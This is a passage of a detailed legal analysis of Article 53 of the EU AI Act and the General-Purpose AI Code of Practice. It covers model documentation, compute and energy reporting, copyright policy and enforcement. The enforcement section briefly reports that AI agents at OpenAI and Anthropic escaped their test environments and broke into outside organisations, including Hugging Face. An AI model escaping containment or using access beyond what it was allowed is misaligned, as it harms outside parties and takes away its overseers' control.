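# Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act as the legal basis for the Code of Practice on transparency and copyright

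## The four duties in Article 53 and what signing the Code does

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with AI systems, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot that a company sells to the public. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many different AI systems. Large language models are the usual example.

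Article 53 sets out the basic duties of every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The article states them briefly, and the Act provides for a code of practice to work out the detail. The European Commission published it, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties bind a company whether it signs or not.

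### Who has to comply

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers outside the EU are covered too, and must normally appoint a representative inside it. In its FAQ on the rules for these models, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. The Commission also includes purely internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

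The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute threshold, so the Commission set one in guidelines of July 2025. As a rule, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, so the rules may not cover a narrow model above it and may cover a versatile one below it.

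Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the modification. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

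### The duties, the exemption and the dates

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, has four points in its first paragraph. In plain words, a provider must:

- (a) write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, keep this up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and to national authorities;
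- (b) write, update and make available information for downstream providers, the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own duties under the Act;
- (c) put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to find and respect rights reservations, which are rightsholders' statements that others may not use a work for text and data mining (automated analysis of digital text and data);
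- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training-content summary has to be public. Regulators get the technical documentation on request, while downstream providers should get their information without asking. Point (c) does not require a provider to publish its copyright policy.

The duties also differ in how much guidance the law gives. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of the documentation, and the summary has a template. The copyright duty is a single sentence with no such list or template, and it refers to "state-of-the-art technologies" for finding rights reservations without naming any. Article 53's third paragraph adds a general duty to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

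Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), information on the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly, to exclude monetisation. Under its guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research use or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Many models that developers call "open" have had terms like these.

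The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-content summary because, as Recital 104 of the Act explains, a company can release a model's weights and still reveal very little about its training data or how it respected copyright. The exemption also does not apply to systemic-risk models, which are those with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations is one of them. A provider that releases a systemic-risk model as open source therefore owes all four duties, plus the separate risk-management duties in Article 55.

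The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For example, in December 2026 a model released in May 2025 can still lawfully lack a training-content summary, while a model released in September 2025 has needed one since its release.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a provider gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal Commission request for information.

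### How Article 56 works, and what it gave the drafters

Article 56 governs how a code of practice is drawn up. Holistic AI, which sells AI compliance services, hosts the current wording as *Article 56 Codes of Practice*.

The AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of the Code. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, academics, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". In practice, the AI Office gave the independent experts the larger role. According to the European Commission, 13 of them wrote the Code, and more than 1,000 stakeholders, including providers, contributed.

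The code must aim to cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on how they carry out these commitments or measures. A provider without a systemic-risk model can adhere to only the Article 53 part.

The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the obligations, "taking utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, and publishes the result. If the code is inadequate, or if none was finished by 2 August 2025, the Commission may set common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts after a committee of member states has voted on it. The possibility of compulsory rules gave providers a reason to want the drafting to succeed.

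The AI Office divided the drafting among four working groups. Three dealt with systemic risk, and Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright, which together make up everything in the Code that concerns Article 53. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist who directs the ELLIS Alicante research institute, chaired the transparency side, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University as vice-chair. Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, chaired the copyright side, with Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor in Ottawa, as vice-chair.

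Article 56(2) gave Working Group 1 only one specific instruction, on the means of keeping the documentation up to date. The article lists four issues that a code should include, but two of them are about systemic risk. Another is the adequate level of detail for the training-content summary, but Article 53(1)(d) makes the AI Office responsible for that summary's template, which the Office wrote separately from the Code.

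Article 56(2) does not mention copyright, and there was no other specific instruction on it. Peukert and Castets-Renard worked from the general aim of covering Article 53, from the one sentence in point (c), and from existing copyright law. Some companies later complained that the Code goes beyond the Act. For documentation, anyone can test this complaint by comparing the Code's form with the annexes. It is harder to test for copyright, because the only standard is the duty to have a policy that complies with EU law, and people can reasonably disagree about what such a policy needs.

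The group also worked fast, publishing drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had until 30 March to comment on the third, according to the chairs' opening statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Article 56 required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* noted that this was more than two months after the deadline.

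The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties applied, according to *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. According to the same entry, the Commission concluded in its opinion that the twelve commitments in the Code's three chapters met the requirements of Article 56(6). The Commission left the Code open to later monitoring and adaptation, and the Board was to issue its own assessment separately.

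Ten of the Code's twelve commitments concern systemic risk, one covers documentation, and one covers the copyright policy. None covers the training-content summary, so a company that signs the Code and fulfils every commitment still has to meet that duty separately.

### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 53(4), a provider can rely on a code of practice, follow a harmonised standard, or show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

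Following a harmonised standard would be the safest choice, but none exists yet for Article 53. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to comply with its duties, as far as the standard covers them, unless someone shows otherwise. The Code is formally a stopgap, since providers may rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published".

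The choice for providers today is therefore whether to sign the Code. The main attraction of signing is a more predictable regulator. The European Commission says in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It also promises them less paperwork. Under Article 101, it must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

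Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Commission has promised to enforce the duties in full from then on.

The Commission says that signing the Code gives providers more legal certainty. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, advised clients that the Code does not provide legal certainty, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The firm is right about the law, since the Commission could in principle find that a provider had fully followed the copyright chapter and still breached Article 53(1)(c). But it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for doing what it had called adequate, and I expect most signatories are relying on that.

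A provider that does not sign can comply in its own way, reusing documents it already has and avoiding commitments that it thinks the Act does not require. But it has to argue, for each duty, that its own measures are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's, and warn that non-signatories may get more requests for information.

Most of the large Western developers signed. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026, but by September 2026 its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. Six are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The other 15 are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb,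 Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Since April, the Commission had added AI Studio Delta and removed eight companies without giving a reason. The eight were little-known firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the change hardly affects how much of the market the Code covers.

Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

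xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code and called the copyright part overreach. Article 56 provides for the opposite kind of partial adherence, by smaller providers that need only the Article 53 part. The Commission still accepted xAI's signature, but states that the company must show compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

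Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the old wording of Article 56(6), which granted this power. The Commission never used it for the Code. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the power. It also moved the adequacy assessment from the AI Office and the Board to the Commission, and the Board now gives an opinion.

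According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate".

But the legislators did not amend Article 53(4), and its last sentence still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice". Read literally, that now describes every provider, because no code has ever been approved by implementing act and none can be any more. Even signatories would then have to show alternative adequate means of compliance, and the paragraph's opening sentence, which lets providers rely on codes, would have almost no purpose.

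The better reading is that "approved" now means "assessed as adequate". A recital cannot override the text of an article, but it is good evidence of what the legislators meant, and this reading gives both sentences of Article 53(4) an effect. The Commission's page still describes the Code as adequate on the strength of the 2025 assessments, so the Commission evidently sees no need for a new one. Even if a court read "approved" literally, a signatory could present its adherence to the Code as its alternative means of compliance, so the leftover word should make little difference to signatories.

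The change matters more for companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta. The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity, which was one way it might have come to apply to them. The Commission can still set binding common rules under Article 56(9), but because a code now exists, the AI Office would first have to find it inadequate.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, citing EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, that the requests also covered copyright, and its subheading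 describes an avalanche of copyright-related requests.

The press reports do not name the article behind those questions. Article 55 does not cover copyright, so the questions almost certainly rest on Article 53, most likely on the copyright policy duty. That makes them the closest thing so far to enforcement of the four duties, although a request for information is a way to gather facts and not an accusation of a breach.

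The better-known inquiries concern the management of systemic risk, which falls under Article 55 rather than Article 53. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

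*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has announced no proceedings and no fine under Article 53, so nobody outside the Commission yet knows how much documentation it will accept as enough, or how it will judge a non-signatory's alternative means of compliance.

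## Documenting the model for regulators and downstream companies

The first two duties in Article 53 require a provider to document its model for regulators and for downstream providers. The Code's transparency chapter combines the minimum contents listed in Annexes XI and XII into one form. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

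### What the two annexes require

The table compares Section 1 of Annex XI, which applies to all providers, with the list of information for downstream companies in Annex XII.

| Item | Annex XI, Section 1 (regulators) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of AI system the model can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | Yes | Yes |
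| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Modality (text, image and so on) and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | Yes | Yes |
| Type, provenance and curation of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software, and software versions | No | Yes |
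| Design of the model and the training process, with reasons | Yes | No |
| Amount and scope of data, how the provider obtained it, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | No |
| Computing resources and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |

Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model can write less, but Annex XII has no such qualification.

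Section 2 of Annex XI adds three items for systemic-risk models: evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and the architecture of the wider system. The Code covers these in its safety and security chapter.

The annexes don't specify how precise the figures must be, how to measure energy, or how long to keep the records. Working Group 1 had to settle these questions.

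### Measures 1.1 to 1.3

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* contains one commitment and three measures. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to document every item in the Model Documentation Form by the time it places the model on the EU market. The signatory can use its own format as long as it covers the same items. It must update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep old versions until 10 years after the model went on the market.

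A new version of a model doesn't usually need a new file. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This makes the 10-year rule less clear, because the chapter does not specify whether an updated model restarts the period. If the period runs from the model's first release, a provider that replaces its documentation in year nine has to keep the old version for only one more year. It is therefore safer to count from the latest release.

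Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to publish contact details, normally on its website, that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request access to information. The AI Office sets the deadline for a response in its request. National authorities request information through the AI Office, typically to check a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, that one company built on another company's model.

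Downstream providers get the items that the form marks for them. They can also request any other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own legal duties. The signatory must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but may protect its trade secrets.

The chapter is slightly inconsistent about whether downstream providers have to ask for the basic information. According to the form's instructions, signatories should provide it proactively, but Measure 1.2 describes the contact details as a way to request it. A model provider can avoid the problem by including the information in its developer documentation or sending it with the contract.

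A downstream provider that gets no answer can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* requires the Commission to let the complainant comment before it closes them.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check the quality of the records, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended changes. It encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but names none. Ordinary version control with restricted editing rights would probably be enough.

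### Who sees what on the form

The Model Documentation Form has three columns of checkboxes, one each for the AI Office, national competent authorities and downstream providers. All three see basic facts such as the model's name, release dates, general architecture, intended uses and types of training data. The form's categories for data sources come from the template for the training-content summary.

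Only the AI Office and national authorities see how the provider trained the model, why it made its main design choices, how it obtained the data, and how it looked for illegal content and bias. Information about the hardware and software needed to run the model goes only to downstream providers.

The form also recommends writing about 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 300 on how the provider obtained and selected its data. A company that already keeps good internal records could probably draft these answers in a few days.

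For most quantities, the AI Office gets a number with at least two significant figures, national authorities get a range or a rounded number, and downstream providers get nothing. The main exception is the number of parameters, for which downstream providers get a range.

### Measuring compute and energy

Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act, a binding measure that supplements the law, to set methods for measuring compute and energy. Kroet reported in November 2024 that AI Office officials planned to do this once they had a suitable method. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted or proposed one.

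The latest public step is a consultation that ran from April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation is part of a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions, which may also lead to an energy label (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*).

The July 2026 amendment to the Act (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the Commission's power to adopt such an act. After adoption, Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Providers will therefore probably have to use their own methods well into 2027. Until an official method exists, the form requires them to describe the method they used.

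For compute, they can borrow from the Commission's guidelines, which describe two methods for checking whether a model exceeds the Act's thresholds:

- **From the hardware:** multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved.
- **From the model:** multiply 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

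The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The rule fits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It overstates the compute of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, unless the provider counts only those.

The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within a 30% margin of error if the provider documents its assumptions. For an ordinary model, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. To check whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also include compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including samples it later discarded. Compute used for evaluations and failed experiments doesn't count in either case.

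Energy use is harder to report because the Commission has not published a method for measuring it. The form requires the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, but does not specify whether this covers only the chips, the whole servers, or the data centre including cooling. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a paper on how to apply the EU's rules in practice, recommends measuring all the servers together. Without a common rule, two companies could report quite different figures for identical training runs.

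A provider may enter "N/A" for energy consumption if a cloud or hardware company has not given it critical information, but it must describe what is missing. This should be rare, since Annex XI allows providers to estimate energy consumption from the computing resources used.

*AI, Climate, and Regulation* also argues that the reporting duty should cover inference (running a model after training). The form requires the amount of compute used for a sample inference task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, but not the energy used, because that also depends on factors other than the model.

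### A worked example

Suppose a provider trains a dense language model with 73 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It uses 4,096 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws a constant 0.7 kW. That speed is about 40% of the peak that the Commission's guidelines assume for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

- **Compute:** 6 × (7.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 operations.
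- **Chip time:** (6.6 × 10^24) ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 1.9 × 10^5 chip-days.
- **Duration:** (1.9 × 10^5) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 46 days.
- **Energy:** (1.9 × 10^5) chip-days × 24 hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 3,200 MWh, before cooling and other equipment.

The three recipients would read the following:

| Item | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
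| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Training time | 46 days; 1.9 × 10^5 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training energy | 3.2 × 10^3 MWh | 3.2 × 10^3 MWh | Nothing |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | Nothing |

The last row assumes two operations per parameter for each token.

The model's estimated training compute of 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations is below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and would be even if the true figure were 30% higher. But the form requires only the "order of magnitude" for national authorities, so a provider that rounded to the nearest power of ten would report 10^25 and appear to be at the threshold. It should write 10^24 and explain that it has rounded down.

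The rounding also hides less than it seems to, because national authorities get the energy figure to two significant figures and a description of how the provider measured it. If that description gives the chips' speed and power, an authority can use the energy figure to estimate the number of operations at about 6.6 × 10^24.

### How the drafts changed

The first draft, from November 2024, covered documentation of training, testing and evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

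A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much more demanding list. Model providers would have had to give downstream providers the exact number of parameters, and give regulators all test results, the names of companies that supplied data workers, the location of the training hardware, and the emissions from training. The final form includes none of these requirements.

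The third draft turned the list into a form with three columns and introduced ranges for the number of parameters. It required evaluation results only for systemic-risk models. Signatories had to keep old documentation for 10 years after withdrawing the model and answer requests "in a timely manner".

In the final Code, providers commit to keeping the documentation for 10 years from the model's release, which is usually a shorter period than in the third draft. National authorities get rounded figures for data, training time and compute, while that draft had only exact ones. The form no longer includes evaluation fields, and the safety and security chapter covers evaluations for systemic-risk models. Most of these changes reduced what providers have to disclose, but the 14-day deadline for answering information requests helps downstream providers.

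### Trade secrets and public access

Some developers worry that documentation will give away trade secrets. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) notes that detailed disclosure can expose a company's advantages in training methods, data sources and architecture. The worry is reasonable, since anyone who knows the numbers of parameters and tokens in the example above can estimate roughly what the training cost.

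Information that companies give regulators has strong protection. Article 53(7) extends the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to all information obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets. Under the Code, a regulator's request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The European Commission's 2026 procedural rules also require outside experts who evaluate models to maintain security protocols, and the Commission must consider any contracts these experts have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

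A company that faces a fine can get access to the Commission's file, which might contain a competitor's documents. But only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted versions, and they may not pass on the contents.

Downstream providers are a bigger risk because a popular model may have thousands of them, including competitors. The third draft of the form expressly applied Article 78 to them. The equivalent sentence in the final form mentions only the AI Office and national authorities, although the chapter's introduction still refers to all recipients. A provider that shares secrets with customers should therefore include a confidentiality clause in its contracts.

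The opposite objection is that the public sees none of this documentation. Mamirov and colleagues argue that transparency depends on what outsiders can access and verify, and want developers to publish their documentation in a machine-readable format. The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that works on measuring software's emissions, criticises the Act for requiring energy figures but not measurements of carbon emissions.

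The Code could do little about public access to the technical documentation. Article 53 makes the documentation available only to authorities, so compulsory publication would have gone beyond the Act. The Code therefore only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information. This legal limit is a good defence of the Code, but it does not justify the Act's choice to keep all of the documentation from the public. Publishing a rounded energy figure, for example, would let the public know roughly how much electricity a model took to train while revealing little about how the company trained it.

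### Where the form falls short of the Act

Annex XII requires the number of parameters, but the Code's documentation form gives downstream providers only a range, which can be wide (100 to 500 billion, for example). The best argument for giving a range is that Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets, but this doesn't apply to a company that has already published the exact number. Such a company should give downstream providers that number. National authorities also get only a range, although Annex XI requires the number. They can ask the AI Office to obtain the exact figure if they need it.

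Annex XI and the second draft both require the documentation for regulators to describe the technical means of integration, but the final form marks this item for downstream providers only. This looks like a mistake, but it matters little because the signatory has to write the description anyway and can include it in the regulators' copy.

The most serious gap in the final documentation form is that it has no field for the model's testing process or evaluation results, both of which Article 53(1)(a) requires in the technical documentation.

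Annex XI gives the drafters' choice some support, because it mentions evaluation results only in the section on systemic-risk models. But the wording of Article 53 is the stronger argument, because the article applies to all models and the annex lists only the minimum. The Commission found the Code adequate, so it is unlikely to fine a signatory for following the form, but adding the results takes little work.

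A careful provider should attach a short description of how it tested the model. For each important test, it should record the test's name and version, the date, the model version, the settings, the score, and any serious failures and known limitations.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free templates that cover evaluation metrics and performance. The templates are written for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so a model provider would need to adapt them. The paper also recommends keeping each version of the documentation unchanged, so that others can reconstruct past results.

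The same attachment would help downstream providers. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the form has no field for these either. Without the attachment, they have to ask the provider and may wait 14 days for an answer.

The Commission could resolve some of these mismatches itself, since Article 53(6) allows it to amend both annexes by delegated act to keep up with technological developments.

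### How complete documentation is in practice

Completed forms are confidential, so outside researchers can study only what companies publish. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models and took the majority result for each item. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety.

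These scores are weak evidence of whether a company complies with Article 53, because the researchers used Annex IV, which covers high-risk AI systems, as their legal baseline. They gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks and only 1% to energy use, so a company could fill in the Code's form perfectly and still score badly.

Their separate review of 100 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, found that the cards were badly standardised, with usage information under 97 different headings. But more than 90% included evaluation metrics, so most providers probably already have the results that the Code's form leaves out.

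## Writing and running a copyright policy

The third duty, in Article 53(1)(c), is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly with rights reservations. Working Group 1 had to decide what the policy should contain.

### How a rights reservation works

Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission, and training a model involves copying a very large number of works. Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, lets anyone copy works for text and data mining without asking or paying if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For works that are freely available online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Recital 18 gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples.

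Once a rightsholder has reserved the right, the exception no longer covers the work, and a company that wants to train on it needs a licence.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, took the view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

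That view may never become law. The opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists no judgment yet. The Advocate General also advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He warns in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), so the Court may get another chance to decide.

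### Why a policy does not settle liability

The AI Act requires a copyright policy, but copyright law determines whether a particular act of copying was legal. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Peukert and Castets-Renard state that following their chapter "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights". National courts decide who has infringed, and the Commission enforces the policy duty. Under Recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office should not check the training data work by work.

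A company with a careful policy can therefore still owe an author damages for illegally copying a novel. If a company has no policy, it breaches the Act even if it trained only on licensed books and infringed no copyright. One mistake by a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) is unlikely to interest the Commission, but months of ignored rights reservations would suggest that the company never applied its policy.

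Suppose a news site reserves its rights in the metadata of every page, but its robots.txt file, which sets out where crawlers may go, allows all crawlers everywhere. A provider that has signed the Code wants to train on the articles.

### Measure 1.1: write one document and put someone in charge

Article 53 does not specify whether the policy must be in writing or who should run it. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory describes its policy in a single document, covers all the general-purpose models it has on the EU market, and assigns responsibility for carrying out the policy. A company has probably failed this measure if the engineers who run its crawler have never seen the document. In the news site's case, the document should state which signals the crawlers read, who decides whether to add new ones, and what happens to pages already collected when a reservation appears.

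The second draft of the Code required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the third draft and the final text only encourage it. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, criticises this change in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), arguing that creators need such information to enforce their reservations of rights.

However, the final Code is stricter about crawlers than the third draft, which mentioned publishing information about them only as an example of a reasonable measure. Signatories must now publish information about their crawlers and how they handle rights reservations, and offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. The news site needs this information more than any other, because it shows whether the provider reads the site's metadata.

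### Measure 1.2: respect paywalls and skip pirate sites

The copyright directive's exception covers only "lawfully accessible" works, but the AI Act does not explain how a crawler should tell. The second draft required reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access. The final chapter has two narrower rules:

- Crawlers must not circumvent effective technical protections such as paywalls.
- They must skip websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

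COMMUNIA welcomed the first rule because the older wording on lawful access could have been read in conflicting ways. The new rules are easier to check, but they do not stop a crawler from taking a pirated novel from an ordinary blog that has no paywall and that no authority has listed. The measure also does not clearly cover an employee who downloads a collection of pirated books through a file-sharing network, because it deals with web crawling.

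The Advocate General reads the exception more strictly and, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), would rule out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, which are large unauthorised collections of books and papers. A sensible policy bans these sources no matter how the company gets the files.

The first draft encouraged signatories to avoid sites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* objected that the list repeats stakeholders' allegations and contains no findings of illegality. The final version relies on official findings instead and provides for an EU web page linking to the national lists. Since the measure depends on a site's status at the time of crawling, a provider should keep dated copies of the lists it used.

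Our news site's free articles pass both tests, but its subscriber-only articles are off limits. If the site found those articles in a model's answers, it would have good reason to suspect that a crawler had bypassed the paywall.

### Measure 1.3: obey robots.txt and other agreed signals

The Act does not specify how a provider should find reservations of rights, and the Code of Practice makes robots.txt the minimum. The file can set different rules for different crawlers and for different parts of a site. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the current specification, RFC 9309, in 2022.

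Signatories must also obey any other machine-readable protocol that a standards organisation has adopted, or that is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. This commitment is firmer than the third draft's, which required only "best efforts" to follow these other protocols.

Suppose the news site's metadata uses the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed through a community group of the web standards body W3C. TDMRep is not a formal W3C standard, and participants in the EU discussions have not yet agreed on it. The provider can therefore take the articles without breaking Measure 1.3.

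A provider that ignored the metadata would still be taking a serious legal risk. The metadata is machine-readable, and the directive's recital mentions metadata, so a court would probably find that the site had reserved its rights. Measure 1.3 also preserves the right to make a reservation in any appropriate manner. A careful provider should read the metadata, which takes little extra work because its crawler already downloads the page.

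Reservations in ordinary language are harder to deal with. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected one in a photo website's terms of use, because the photographer had not shown that software in 2021, when the copying took place, could act on it. Cornelißen reports that the Advocate General would accept such terms if current crawlers can reliably understand them. Under both views, whether a reservation counts depends on the technology of the time. Companies that sell language models will find it increasingly hard to argue that their software can't understand a reservation such as "You may not use our articles to train AI."

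### Who wants which signals

Rightsholders and civil society groups criticised the first draft's focus on robots.txt. COMMUNIA listed three weaknesses:

- A site could not use it to refuse a particular use, such as AI training, for all crawlers at once.
- Only the website's operator controls the file, and the operator often doesn't own the rights. A freelance photographer can't edit a newspaper's robots.txt.
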